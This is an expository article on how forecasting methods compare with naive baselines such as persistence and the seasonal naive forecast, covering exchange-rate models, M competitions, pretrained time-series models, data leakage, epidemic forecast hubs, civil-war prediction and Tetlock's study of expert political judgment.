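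One reason is the cost of estimating anything else. Suppose a forecaster thinks the series may have a trend and estimates it from the last n steps. Even if the true trend is zero, the estimate has a variance of σ²/n, and projecting it h steps ahead multiplies that by h². The expected squared error becomes

hσ²(1 + h/n)

Estimating one unnecessary parameter from 44 months of data makes the squared error of a 12-month-ahead forecast 27% higher than persistence's, and the typical error 13% higher.

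*Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) tested the leading economic theories of exchange rates in this way. The theories fitted past data well. They explained a currency's value by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation, and one also included trade balances. Meese and Rogoff started with data from March 1973, made their first forecasts in November 1976, and re-estimated every model each month until mid-1981. They also supplied the models with the actual future values of money supply, income and the other variables, a large advantage that no real forecaster would have had.

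In the main comparison, no model had a lower error than persistence at any horizon from one month to a year. The table shows a second attempt, in which price levels replaced the money supplies. The figures are root-mean-square errors twelve months ahead, in approximate percent.

| Exchange rate | No change | Frenkel-Bilson | Dornbusch-Frankel | Hooper-Morton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
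| Dollar/yen | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Dollar/pound | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Dollar against a basket | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

The best theory-based model in each row has an error 9% to 23% larger than persistence. Estimating one or two useless parameters would add about that much error, but Meese and Rogoff doubted that this was the main cause. When they took the coefficients from economic theory instead of estimating them, the models still forecast less accurately than persistence at horizons under a year.

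A few of the many variants Meese and Rogoff tried beat persistence. One beat it by 4.8 percentage points for the yen at twelve months. Some pairs of forecasts, averaged with estimated weights, also beat it at one month, but no pair did so for more than one currency, which looks like luck. The sample is also small, since a period of less than five years contains only four twelve-month forecasts that don't overlap. Meese and Rogoff therefore claimed only that the models were not significantly better than persistence. Persistence was also a poor forecast, with a typical error of 18% for the yen a year ahead.

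*Was it Real?*, a follow-up covering data to 1984, found that the models did "somewhat less badly" in the later years. Rogoff and Yu-chin Chen later reported an exception for countries such as Australia and New Zealand, whose currencies move with the world prices of the commodities they export.

### The seasonal naive forecast and the scaled error

For anything with a regular cycle, such as a toy shop's sales, the seasonal naive forecast is a stronger baseline than persistence. *Low-hanging fruit*, another textbook chapter, points out that this forecast is optimal when each value equals the one from a cycle earlier plus random noise, just as persistence is optimal for a random walk. The cycle can be difficult to choose because a series may have more than one. Daily shop sales, for example, have both weekly and yearly patterns, and the seasonal naive forecast can follow only one of them.

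Comparing forecasts across many series also requires an error measure that works for all of them. An average error in dollars can't be combined with one in megawatts. Percentage errors avoid that problem but become infinite when the true value is zero, as it often is for a slow-selling product. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler (2006) proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the forecast's average error by the average error of one-step-ahead persistence forecasts on the past data.

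For the series 10, 12, 11, 13, persistence would have missed by 2, 1 and 2, an average of 1.67. If a model forecasts 15 for the next value and the outcome is 13.5, its error is 1.5 and its scaled error is 1.5 / 1.67 = 0.9.

A scaled error below 1 is often misread as proof that a model beat persistence. The divisor comes from past data, and the period being forecast may be calmer, so persistence may also score below 1. In this example, persistence would have forecast 13, missed by 0.5 and scored 0.3. At long horizons, people often make the opposite mistake and assume that a score above 1 means the model lost to persistence. On a random walk, the typical error of persistence grows with the square root of the horizon, so persistence scores about 3.5 twelve steps ahead, and a model that scores 2 is doing very well. The safe procedure is to compute the baseline's scaled error on the same test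 data and compare it with the model's. For seasonal series, many researchers now divide by the past error of the seasonal naive forecast instead.

### The M4 and M5 competitions

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organized public contests, known as the M competitions, since the early 1980s. In M4, held in 2018, entrants forecast 100,000 hourly to yearly series from business, economics and other fields. Makridakis and colleagues compared 61 methods, six of them pure machine learning. Only one of the six beat persistence, which forecasts that the last observed value will repeat, applied to seasonally adjusted data. None of them beat a simple average of three versions of exponential smoothing, a decades-old technique that forecasts from a weighted average of past values, with the most weight on recent ones.

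The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network that learned from many series at once. This method's error was nearly 10% lower than the simple average's. A neural network could therefore help, but the entrants who relied on machine learning alone produced less accurate forecasts than a formula from the 1950s.

Machine learning did better in the M5 competition in 2020. Entrants forecast daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores for 28 days, using prices and holidays as well as past sales if they wished. The winner averaged several sets of LightGBM decision trees, and its error was 22.4% below that of the best benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing. Of the 5,507 teams, about 48% beat persistence, 36% beat the seasonal naive forecast and 7.5% beat the exponential smoothing benchmark. The best of so many entries has usually been lucky as well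 as good, so the 22.4% probably overstates the winner's advantage on new data. Still, machine learning could draw on related series and price data, which exponential smoothing could not use.

### One-layer models and missing language models

By 2022 researchers were adapting transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to forecast hundreds of steps ahead. Zeng and colleagues compared five of them with what they called an "embarrassingly simple" model in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022). It forecasts each future value as a weighted sum of past values:

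forecast for step h = w₁ × (latest value) + w₂ × (value before it) + … + a constant

Each future step has its own set of weights. Persistence is the case where the latest value has a weight of one and all other values have a weight of zero. The seasonal naive forecast instead gives the weight of one to the value one cycle back. *QuLTSF* (2024) describes two refinements. NLinear subtracts the latest value before the calculation and adds it back afterward, and DLinear handles the trend and the seasonal pattern separately.

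On nine public datasets, including electricity use, road traffic and weather, the linear models had lower errors than the transformers in nearly every test, typically by 20% to 50%. On daily exchange rates, even persistence beat the transformers. At 96 days ahead, its squared error on standardized data was 0.081, against 0.148 for the best transformer. The transformers' developers had compared their models mainly with one another, although Meese and Rogoff had tested exchange-rate models against persistence nearly forty years earlier.

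Zeng and colleagues noted that the linear model copes badly with sudden changes in a series. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) found that it works by learning periodic patterns, and that it struggles when a series has none or when several series have different periods. Within months of the Zeng paper, Yuqi Nie and colleagues released PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in short segments and had lower errors than DLinear on most of the same datasets. But these datasets were a narrow test of either kind of model, and critics later objected that many of them were alike.

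Other researchers tried applying language models to numerical data, hoping that a network trained on text had learned something general about sequences. Tan and colleagues tested this in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) by altering three such forecasters, Time-LLM, CALF and OneFitsAll. In one version they removed the language model entirely, and in the others they replaced it with a single small layer or block that had not been trained on text. They left the rest of the design unchanged and retrained each version.

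With 13 datasets and two error measures, each forecaster had 26 comparisons. At least one of the three versions without the language model beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. This count favors the stripped versions, because a language model that made no difference would still lose to the best of three alternatives most of the time by chance. But the language model was by far the largest and slowest part of each system, and these results give no sign that it improved the forecasts enough to justify the extra computation.

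The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the wider evidence mixed. It also warns that if an experiment removes the language model and also changes the data preparation or the amount of tuning, it has tested a different system. Tan's experiment mostly avoids that problem, but it covers only three designs from 2023 and 2024, and only forecasts made from numbers. A language model that reads the news may help forecast a series that depends on the news.

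### Pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

The models that now lead the field are pretrained on large collections of time series instead of text. They can then forecast new series without further training. Examples are Amazon's Chronos-2, Google's TimesFM and TiRex from the Austrian company NXAI.

In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) tested such models on 100 forecasting tasks from energy, retail, health and other fields. To compute a model's skill score, they divide its error on each task by that of the seasonal naive forecast and take the geometric mean of these ratios, so halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out. One can then calculate the skill of one model over any other by dividing their average ratios, as in the table, which uses the scaled error of point forecasts.

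| Method | Skill over seasonal naive | Chronos-2's skill over this method |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 35.5% | |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 30.2% | 7.6% |
| TiRex | 30.0% | 7.9% |
| Chronos-Bolt (an older Amazon model) | 26.5% | 12.2% |
| CatBoost (decision trees trained on each task) | 23.7% | 15.5% |
| Ensemble of statistical methods | 16.4% | 22.8% |
| Automatically tuned ARIMA | 11.6% | 27.0% |
| Seasonal naive | 0% | 35.5% |
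| Persistence | −16.7% | 44.7% |

ARIMA is a standard statistical method that forecasts from past values and past errors. Chronos-2's advantage can therefore be 45% or 15%, depending on the baseline. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) is one of the benchmarks that measure skill against persistence, an easy baseline, so its scores are not comparable with those in the table. On fev-bench's tasks, a model with 10% skill over persistence would on average do worse than the seasonal naive forecast.

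Part of Chronos-2's lead comes from extra information, such as planned promotions or weather, which the statistical ensemble did not have. TiRex does not use that information either, yet its error is 16% below the ensemble's. The ensemble was also at a disadvantage because Shchur and colleagues limited it to the last 1,000 values of each series and gave it the seasonal naive forecast's score on four tasks where it ran out of time. When they repeatedly resampled the 100 tasks to measure uncertainty, Chronos-2's lead over every other model was larger than chance would explain, but TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 were too close to rank.

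The same three models also lead the older benchmark *GIFT-Eval* (2024), which has 97 tasks, and Amazon reports a skill of about 30% there for Chronos-2. Newer models have since overtaken Chronos-2 on fev-bench. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists Google's TimesFM-3 first among 29 methods. TabPFN-3.5 came sixth, although its developers built it for ordinary tables of data and gave it no special training on time series.

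A model that beats a naive forecast on average may still lose to it on some tasks. On fev-bench, the seasonal naive forecast won 20% of its comparisons with the 20 other methods, although those include persistence and other weak methods. Chronos-2 lost 12.8% of its comparisons with all other methods. Most of those methods were stronger than the seasonal naive forecast, so Chronos-2 probably lost to that forecast on fewer than one task in eight.

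*TS-Arena* (2025) gives a similar figure for 186 series on electricity prices, demand and generation in Germany, Finland and the United States. It uses a chess-style rating system, and the ratings imply that Chronos-2 would lose to the seasonal naive forecast in about 11% of rounds, though the margins of error on both ratings are large. Two versions of another pretrained model, VisionTS++, had higher errors than the seasonal naive forecast over the rounds they entered. TS-Arena left out electricity generated from coal and gas, which often stays at zero for long periods and then spikes. Persistence is almost perfect while generation stays at zero, so including these series would probably have made the baselines look better.

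Pretrained models therefore still outperform simple baselines, and on fev-bench they also outperform tuned statistical methods by a smaller margin. This does not guarantee better forecasts of a particular company's sales, and checking the seasonal naive forecast on those figures takes a few minutes.

### Training data that overlaps with the test

Most of these results are backtests on public data, which may have been in a pretrained model's training data. Leakage can also be indirect. *TS-Arena* gives the example of a model trained on a city's bus passenger numbers and tested on its metro passenger numbers from the same months. The model never trained on the metro numbers, but the bus numbers reflect the same holidays and strikes. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) concludes that the size of this effect is largely unknown.

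Shchur and colleagues rely on developers to report which test datasets their models trained on. They argue that this is the only practical option for a public benchmark, because nobody can reliably tell from a finished model whether it saw the test data, and waiting months for new outcomes slows development. They discard a model's results on any task it trained on and substitute Chronos-Bolt's scores. For Salesforce's Moirai-2.0, the overlap was 28% of the tasks. When they instead dropped the ten tasks that any of the other models had seen, the ranking did not change, and TimesFM-2.5's skill on probability forecasts rose from 42.2% to 43.0%. Most of the team worked at Amazon, which also makes Chronos-2 and Chronos-Bolt, so an outside check would be useful.

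*TS-Arena* requires forecasts before the outcomes exist. Its published results for 2025 are a backtest, but they include each model only after its release date, so it could not have trained on the outcomes. Chronos-Bolt, released in November 2024, was included all year and had an average scaled error of 0.723, 26% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's 0.975. That reduction is almost the same as its skill on fev-bench. The two tests cover different series and average the errors differently, but the match makes it unlikely that leakage produced most of this model's gain.

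In *LiveHouse-TS*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested eight pretrained models and four classical methods on live data from June 2026. The ten data streams included river flow, air quality and the price of bitcoin. They conclude that the pretrained models "consistently outperform" the classical ones, but one of the pretrained models, Toto-1.0 from the software company Datadog, had the worst average rank of all twelve on squared error. Its rank was 10.7, compared with 9.0 for the seasonal naive forecast. TimesFM-2.5 had the best, 3.3.

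For probability forecasts, the ranking nearly reversed. Toto-1.0 ranked near the top, while TimesFM-2.5 fell below ARIMA. Wen and colleagues attribute the reversal to models that handle changing conditions poorly. Yet in their weekly rankings for July, TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 were among the models that alternated in first place. The comparison used only ten streams. The scoring system also treats a model that returns only a single number as if it were certain of that number, so a software setting could also have caused some of the reversal.

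Language models need a separate check because their training data may include the outcomes. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) splits the test period at June 2024, the training cutoff of two language models. The performance of two time-series models trained on neither half differed by less than 2% between the halves, which suggests that the halves were about equally hard. If a language model did much worse on the second half, it had therefore probably memorized outcomes from the first.

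### How many papers use a weak baseline

The most direct count of weak baselines comes from a neighboring field, the use of machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, and reported in 2024 that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline. Typically, the standard method was outdated, or researchers had run it at a higher accuracy, and so more slowly, than the comparison required.

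In 2019, Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined 18 neural-network methods for recommending items such as products or films, all taken from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar customers bought, often outperformed six of those seven.

The choice of test data can make a time-series forecasting method look better than it is. Most papers on new methods test them on about four datasets. Luis Roque and colleagues showed in 2025 that, by choosing which four to report, they could make 46% of the methods they studied look like the best available, and 77% look like one of the best three.

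## Epidemic and armed-conflict models against a no-change forecast

Epidemic and conflict forecasters run public contests that score a no-change forecast alongside every entrant, so anyone can count how many entrants beat it. Entrants submit forecasts before the outcomes occur, and the organizers choose the baseline. This prevents two common ways of making a model look good, which are fitting it to known outcomes and comparing it with a weak baseline. In the epidemic contests, between a quarter and two-thirds of models beat the assumption that next week would look like this week.

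### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's baseline

In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst opened the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Teams from universities, companies and government agencies sent it weekly forecasts of deaths, cases or hospital admissions in each state.

The hub asked for ranges with probabilities attached, but persistence gives only a single number. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) describes the baseline the hub built to provide those ranges. Its middle forecast is the number of deaths reported in the latest week, and its uncertainty is based on past week-to-week changes in the count. Suppose a state reported 100 deaths last week, and half of its past weekly changes were smaller than 15 in either direction. The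 baseline would then give about a 50% chance that next week's count will be between 85 and 115.

The weighted interval score measures how good such ranges are. For a single range, the score is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. Cramer and colleagues give the example of a 50% range from 40 to 60 when the outcome is 30. The width is 20 and the penalty is four times the miss of 10, so the score is 20 + 40 = 60. For a 95% range the penalty is forty times the miss, because the outcome should rarely fall outside it. The full score combines several ranges with the error of the middle forecast, and a lower score is better. Dividing a model's score by the baseline's gives its relative error, which is one minus the skill score.

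### How many models beat it

Cramer and colleagues compared 28 models' forecasts of deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The 28 included the hub's own baseline and its combined forecast. Seventeen of the other 26 beat the baseline, three of them by 2% or less. The worst model's error was more than three times the baseline's.

The baseline was harder to beat one week ahead than four. One week ahead, 11 models had a lower average error than the baseline, and the best model's error was 30% lower. Four weeks ahead, 19 models beat the baseline, and the best model's error was 43% lower. An epidemic that is growing now will probably still be growing next week, and a no-change forecast misses one week of that growth when made one week ahead and four weeks of it when made four weeks ahead.

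Some of the baseline's largest errors came from bad data. When a state reported a backlog of old deaths all at once, the baseline carried the spike forward, while most models' forecasts did not. But these errors probably explain little of the models' overall advantage, because a second no-change forecast that handled outliers scored no better than the hub's baseline.

Cases were much harder to predict than deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that only 7 of 22 models beat the baseline at state level, and 11 did nationally. The abstract says that most case forecasts outperformed the baseline, but these counts don't support that. Deaths are easier to predict because they follow cases by a few weeks, so models can estimate much of next month's death toll from this month's case count, while cases have no such early signal.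 The models also did worse, relative to the baseline, in small counties than in large ones, although local forecasts would be the most useful.

CDC has run FluSight, a similar contest for influenza, since 2013. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) reports that teams began forecasting hospital admissions in the 2021–22 season, when only 6 of 23 models beat the no-change baseline. The share rose to about two-thirds over the next two seasons. The last row of the table comes from CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*.

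| Forecasts of | Period | Models that beat no change | Rank of the combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths | April 2020 – October 2021 | 17 of 26 (65%) | 1st |
| COVID-19 cases, by state | July 2020 – December 2021 | 7 of 22 (32%) | 2nd |
| Influenza admissions | 2021–22 | 6 of 23 (26%) | 2nd |
| Influenza admissions | 2022–23 | 12 of 18 (67%) | 5th |
| Influenza admissions | 2023–24 | 19 of 28 (68%) | 2nd |

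(The count for cases includes the hub's own combined forecast.)

The analysis of deaths covers 556,050 predictions, but they all concern the same few waves, so a model that beat the baseline by 2% may have done so by chance.

### The combined forecast

Each hub also publishes an ensemble, or combined forecast, which for most of this period was the median of all the submitted forecasts. For COVID-19 deaths, the ensemble's error was 39% below the baseline's, and it was the only forecast to beat the baseline in every location. Such a large and consistent lead is unlikely to be due to luck. The ensemble was rarely the best forecast for any given state and week, but it was seldom among the worst.

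The best individual models came close. Two had errors 37% and 36% below the baseline's, while GT-DeepCOVID, a neural network from Georgia Tech, was 25% below. For influenza, at least one model has beaten the ensemble in every season in the table, but nobody knows before the season which model will do best. The *season summary 2025* from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the best model of 2024–25 an average score of 128.6, against 140.8 for the ensemble.

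Choosing a model by its type doesn't help much either. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) compared statistical, machine-learning and mechanistic models (which simulate how a disease spreads) over ten seasons up to 2024–25. No type was consistently the best, while CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Teams that had taken part for longer also tended to be more accurate. The ensemble is therefore the baseline that matters for a new epidemic model, since it is free, comes out every week and is much harder to beat than a no-change forecast.

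### When the epidemic turns

Hospitals and health agencies most need forecasts when an epidemic is about to take off or subside, and the models did badly at those times. In the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, models generally predicted too few deaths while the numbers were rising and too many while they were falling. The ensemble's 95% prediction intervals for deaths contained fewer than 80% of outcomes in the North Dakota and Florida waves. Its 95% intervals for cases contained fewer than 50% of outcomes during the growth of three waves, including Delta and Omicron. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021.

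A no-change forecast is wrong by design when cases are rising fast. Yet Lopez and colleagues found that it beat most of the teams in periods of growth and decline, because it was less sure of itself. A simplified example with one 95% range shows how this can happen. Last week there were 100 cases. The baseline forecasts 100 again, with a range of 50 to 150. A model detects the growth and forecasts 120, with a range of 110 to 130. The outcome is 150. The score is

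(½ × error of the middle forecast + 0.025 × score of the range) / 1.5

The baseline's range is 100 wide and contains the outcome, so it scores (25 + 2.5) / 1.5 = 18.3. The model's range is 20 wide and misses the outcome by 20. Its interval score is therefore 20 + 40 × 20 = 820, and its overall score is (15 + 20.5) / 1.5 = 23.7. The model predicted the right direction and came closer to the outcome, but its score is 29% worse because its range was far too narrow.

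Only the hub's ensemble and LNQ-ens1 beat the baseline at forecasting cases in all phases of the epidemic. LNQ-ens1 combined three machine-learning models, using weights that its team set by hand each week. It had the best record of all, but its forecasts ended in June 2021 and so did not cover the Delta or Omicron waves.

Many models also extended the current trend for too long. They predicted an increase most often at the peak, when cases were about to stop rising. As with record-breaking weather, though, scoring forecasts only at turning points would favor models that predict turning points too often.

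### Forecasting models written by AI

Google researchers have since used AI to write the forecasting models. Their system is called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A language model writes a forecasting program, the system runs and scores it, and a search procedure selects which programs the language model should try to improve next. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues tested ERA on COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season (*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, 2025). For each forecasting period, ERA selected the program that had done best over the previous six weeks. Its average score was 25.9, against 29.1 for the hub's ensemble, an improvement of 11%. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

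This was a backtest using admissions data as they stood on May 1, 2025. Hospitals often report late or correct their numbers, so end-of-season figures differ from those forecasters had at the time. If a state first reported 60 admissions and later corrected that to 100, the hub's teams would have had to work from 60, while a backtest on final data would start from 100.

Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, measured how much such leakage helped. They obtained Google's forecasts and sorted 1,430 state-week combinations by how much the most recent data point later changed.

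| Later change in the latest data point | ERA's error divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

ERA and the ensemble performed equally well where the data hardly changed. The nine cases with the largest absolute changes, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of ERA's total advantage. Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the whole gain. That may be slightly too strong, since ERA was also 8% better where the latest figure changed by only 1% to 5%, but the reported 11% gain clearly isn't valid. Matching the ensemble would still have been impressive, because few of the human teams' models do.

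ERA then did well in a live test. Google began submitting forecasts to CDC's influenza contest in November 2025 and soon afterward to the hubs for COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that a combination of AI-written models "consistently matched or outperformed" CDC's ensembles for all three diseases. No one could have used revised data this time, because the revisions didn't exist yet. Bracher and Funk describe the performance as convincing.

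Unlike the system in the backtest, the live system combined many AI-written programs instead of choosing one, so part of its success may come from the same averaging that makes the hubs' ensembles strong. The result also covers only one season, and rankings often change from year to year. Google Research (2026) describes its position as "at or near the top" of the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19. Nicholas Reich, who runs those leaderboards, is a consultant on the project and a co-author of the paper. RSV had no public leaderboard, so Google relied on its own analysis. The forecasts are on the hubs' public record, so outsiders can check them. On present evidence, AI-written models are at least as good as the best free forecast of these diseases, but the size of any advantage is uncertain.

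### Civil war and logistic regression

Leakage had a larger effect in research on civil war. The traditional method is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a few facts about a country, such as its income and population, into a probability of war. From 2016, several papers reported that more complex machine-learning models, such as random forests (large collections of decision trees), did far better, and some claimed nearly perfect predictions.

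In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan re-examined 12 papers on predicting civil war. They found errors in four, the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. After they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression, a decades-old method.

Information can leak from the test years when researchers fill in missing data. Records on poor and war-torn countries have many missing values, and researchers use software to estimate them from the rest of the data. If that data includes the test years and whether war broke out in them, the estimate for a country at war will resemble the values of other countries at war. It then contains information about the outcome the model is supposed to predict. A random forest is better than logistic regression at finding such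 a pattern, so the leak helps it more.

If errors had occurred in four of the 12 papers at random, the chance of their occurring in those four would have been 1 in 495. Kapoor and Narayanan may have looked harder at papers with surprising claims, but the corrected results don't depend on that. Those results apply to models from 2019 and earlier. Newer models could do better, and a live contest is the safest way to find out.

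### The VIEWS challenges

VIEWS, a conflict early-warning project at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, has organized two forecasting contests. The first asked for the change in the number of battle deaths, so the no-change forecast was zero everywhere. The second asked for the number of deaths in each country and month from July 2024 to June 2025, with probabilities for different outcomes. Entrants also submitted forecasts for 2018 to 2023. One entry, *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), explains that the main forecasts were for months that had not yet happened.

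The benchmarks in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) include a no-change forecast and a base rate drawn from the past twelve months. If a country had between 20 and 90 battle deaths a month over that year, the base rate gives each of those twelve monthly totals the same probability for any future month. The paper set out the contest in July 2024, just as the forecast period began. It therefore can't show what share of entrants went on to beat the benchmarks in live forecasting, so there is no figure to compare with those for COVID-19 and influenza.

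The twelve-month rule, which forecasts the average of the last twelve months, is hard to beat in a continuing war because it averages out noise. If monthly deaths vary independently around a steady level with variance σ², repeating the last month's figure gives an expected squared error of 2σ². Forecasting the twelve-month average gives σ²(1 + 1/12), which is 46% lower.

In a peaceful country, which is the usual case, all twelve numbers are zero and the rule forecasts zero with certainty. It is almost always exactly right. Suppose the true chance of fighting next month is 2%, and that fighting would kill 50 people. The usual score for a forecast with probabilities, a continuous version of the ranked probability score used for weather, is then 50 times the Brier score:

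| Forecast chance of fighting | Expected score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 0% (the twelve-month rule) | 50 × 0.02 = 1.00 |
| 2% (the true risk) | 50 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.98 |
| 4% | 50 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.02²) = 1.00 |
| 6% | 50 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04²) = 1.06 |

A forecaster who knows the exact risk of war beats the no-change forecast by only 2%, and one who overstates the risk by a factor of two gains nothing. Nobody can estimate such small risks that accurately, so a model can easily lose to the no-change forecast in most of the world's countries even if it contains real information about where war is likely.

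This benchmark would never predict a new war, just as a forecaster who always said "no" in 1884 would never have predicted a tornado. A foreign ministry that wants early warning needs to know whether a model assigns higher risk to the peaceful countries where fighting later breaks out than to those that stay peaceful. Scoring the forecasts for all initially peaceful countries separately would test this, but new wars are so rare that one year of forecasts would include only a handful.

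## Political experts against base rates and crowd averages

Most political questions lack a long series of past data, so governments and newspapers have relied on experts, and for a long time hardly anyone checked how accurate those experts were. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began checking in the 1980s, and later helped run the team that won a forecasting tournament for US intelligence. His first project compared experts with simple statistical rules. The tournament compared forecasting methods with the average forecast of a crowd, which proved much harder to beat than a typical person's forecast.

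### Tetlock's expert study

Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* covers 284 experts, including political scientists, economists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They made about 29,000 predictions (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). The project ran for almost 20 years, and the typical expert had a doctorate and 12 years of experience (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). Each question had three possible outcomes. For example, a government might lose ground at the next election, keep its position or strengthen it, and economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. Experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. They did this for countries both inside and outside their own field.

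Tetlock scored several mechanical forecasting methods in the same way. The simplest, which he nicknamed the dart-throwing chimp, gives each of three possible outcomes a one-in-three chance. Base-rate rules give every government the same forecast, such as a 50% chance of keeping its position, a 25% chance of gaining ground and a 25% chance of losing ground. A base rate from recent years reflects changes sooner than a longer-run one but rests on fewer cases. Extrapolation rules use only data from the country in question and predict that its recent trend will continue, so if inflation rose last year, they give another rise the highest probability. Statistical time-series models, the most elaborate of these methods, estimate how strongly a quantity such as growth depends on its own past values and those of related quantities.

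Dan Gardner and Tetlock report in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that the average expert did slightly better than assigning equal chances to every outcome and slightly worse than simple extrapolation. The time-series models beat all the human forecasters by a wide margin. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, report that experts also had trouble beating base rates on leader turnover, policy changes and economic indicators. LeCompte's review of the book *Expert Political Judgment*, published under the same title, is slightly more favorable and says the average forecaster beat or tied some of the simple rules. Experts were about as accurate outside their own field as in it, though they did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates.

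Tetlock also measured calibration and discrimination separately. Discrimination is how well a set of forecasts separates the events that happen from those that don't. The two are parts of the Brier score:

Brier score = base rate's score + calibration error − discrimination

The equal-chances baseline has no discrimination because it gives every outcome the same probability. Experts discriminated better but were less well calibrated, and the two differences nearly canceled out. To see how, suppose each of the three outcomes occurs a third of the time overall, and an expert's favorite comes true 45% of the time. The expert divides the remaining probability equally between the other two.

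| Forecast | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 0 | 0 | 0.222 |
| Expert gives the favorite 45% | 0 | 0.007 | 0.215 |
| Expert gives the favorite 55% | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.220 |
| Expert gives the favorite 70% | 0.031 | 0.007 | 0.247 |

The expert is equally well informed in all three cases, but overconfidence first removes most of the expert's advantage and then turns it into a disadvantage.

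The average expert in the study beat the chimp, though people usually summarize the study as showing that experts are no better than chimps. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) calls this summary "generally true", and Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, writes more accurately that the experts were "barely more predictive". The more damaging result is that the experts lost to extrapolation, a rule anyone could apply in a minute.

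The average also combines two kinds of expert whose accuracy differed greatly. Tetlock called those who applied one big idea everywhere "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas and doubted them all "foxes". Hedgehogs were less accurate than a forecast that gave every outcome an equal chance. Foxes were more accurate than that forecast and sometimes more accurate than extrapolation, though not by much. Both groups did far worse than the statistical models.

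### Were the questions fair?

The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2007) that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps, because Tetlock had left out "dumb questions". No expert would expect a million percent growth next year, but the study gave them no chance to show it. If the expert in the table who scores 0.220 were also given an equal number of questions with obvious answers, the expert's average would fall to 0.110. The chimp, which assigns equal chances, would stay at 0.222, so the expert's skill would rise from 1% to 50%.

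Adding questions with obvious answers would do much less to help experts against the other rivals. A base-rate rule also gives million-percent growth a chance of about zero, so it would gain as much as the experts. Tetlock later took the view that a fair question is neither hopeless nor trivial. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts*, Tetlock and colleagues remark that in the 1990s Pakistan was obviously more likely than Iceland to get nuclear weapons. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. The samples were small, and beating generalists doesn't show that specialists would have beaten a base rate.

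Experts overestimated the probability of change and of rare events, and did so more than well-read outsiders. Some defended this as the right mistake to make, since a false alarm about a war does less harm than failing to predict one. Tetlock rescored the forecasts to allow for this, as well as for difficulty, near misses and disputed outcomes. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs caught up with foxes only when the credit for near misses was implausibly large. But those adjustments compared one kind of expert with another, and leave open how many false alarms a foreign ministry should accept in exchange for early warnings. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Gardner and Tetlock concede that it is a value judgment whether a few spectacular hits justify many false alarms. The answer depends on how the cost of protection compares with the loss it could prevent, as it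 did for Finley's tornado forecasts.

A more serious limitation is that the experts had little reason to try hard. They answered anonymously, with no prize or public ranking, and many probably gave the first number that came to mind. *Forecasting Tournaments* acknowledges that the study was not designed to bring out people's best performance. A tournament would test their best performance, and it needed a harder baseline than random guessing.

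### Why a plain average beats most of its members

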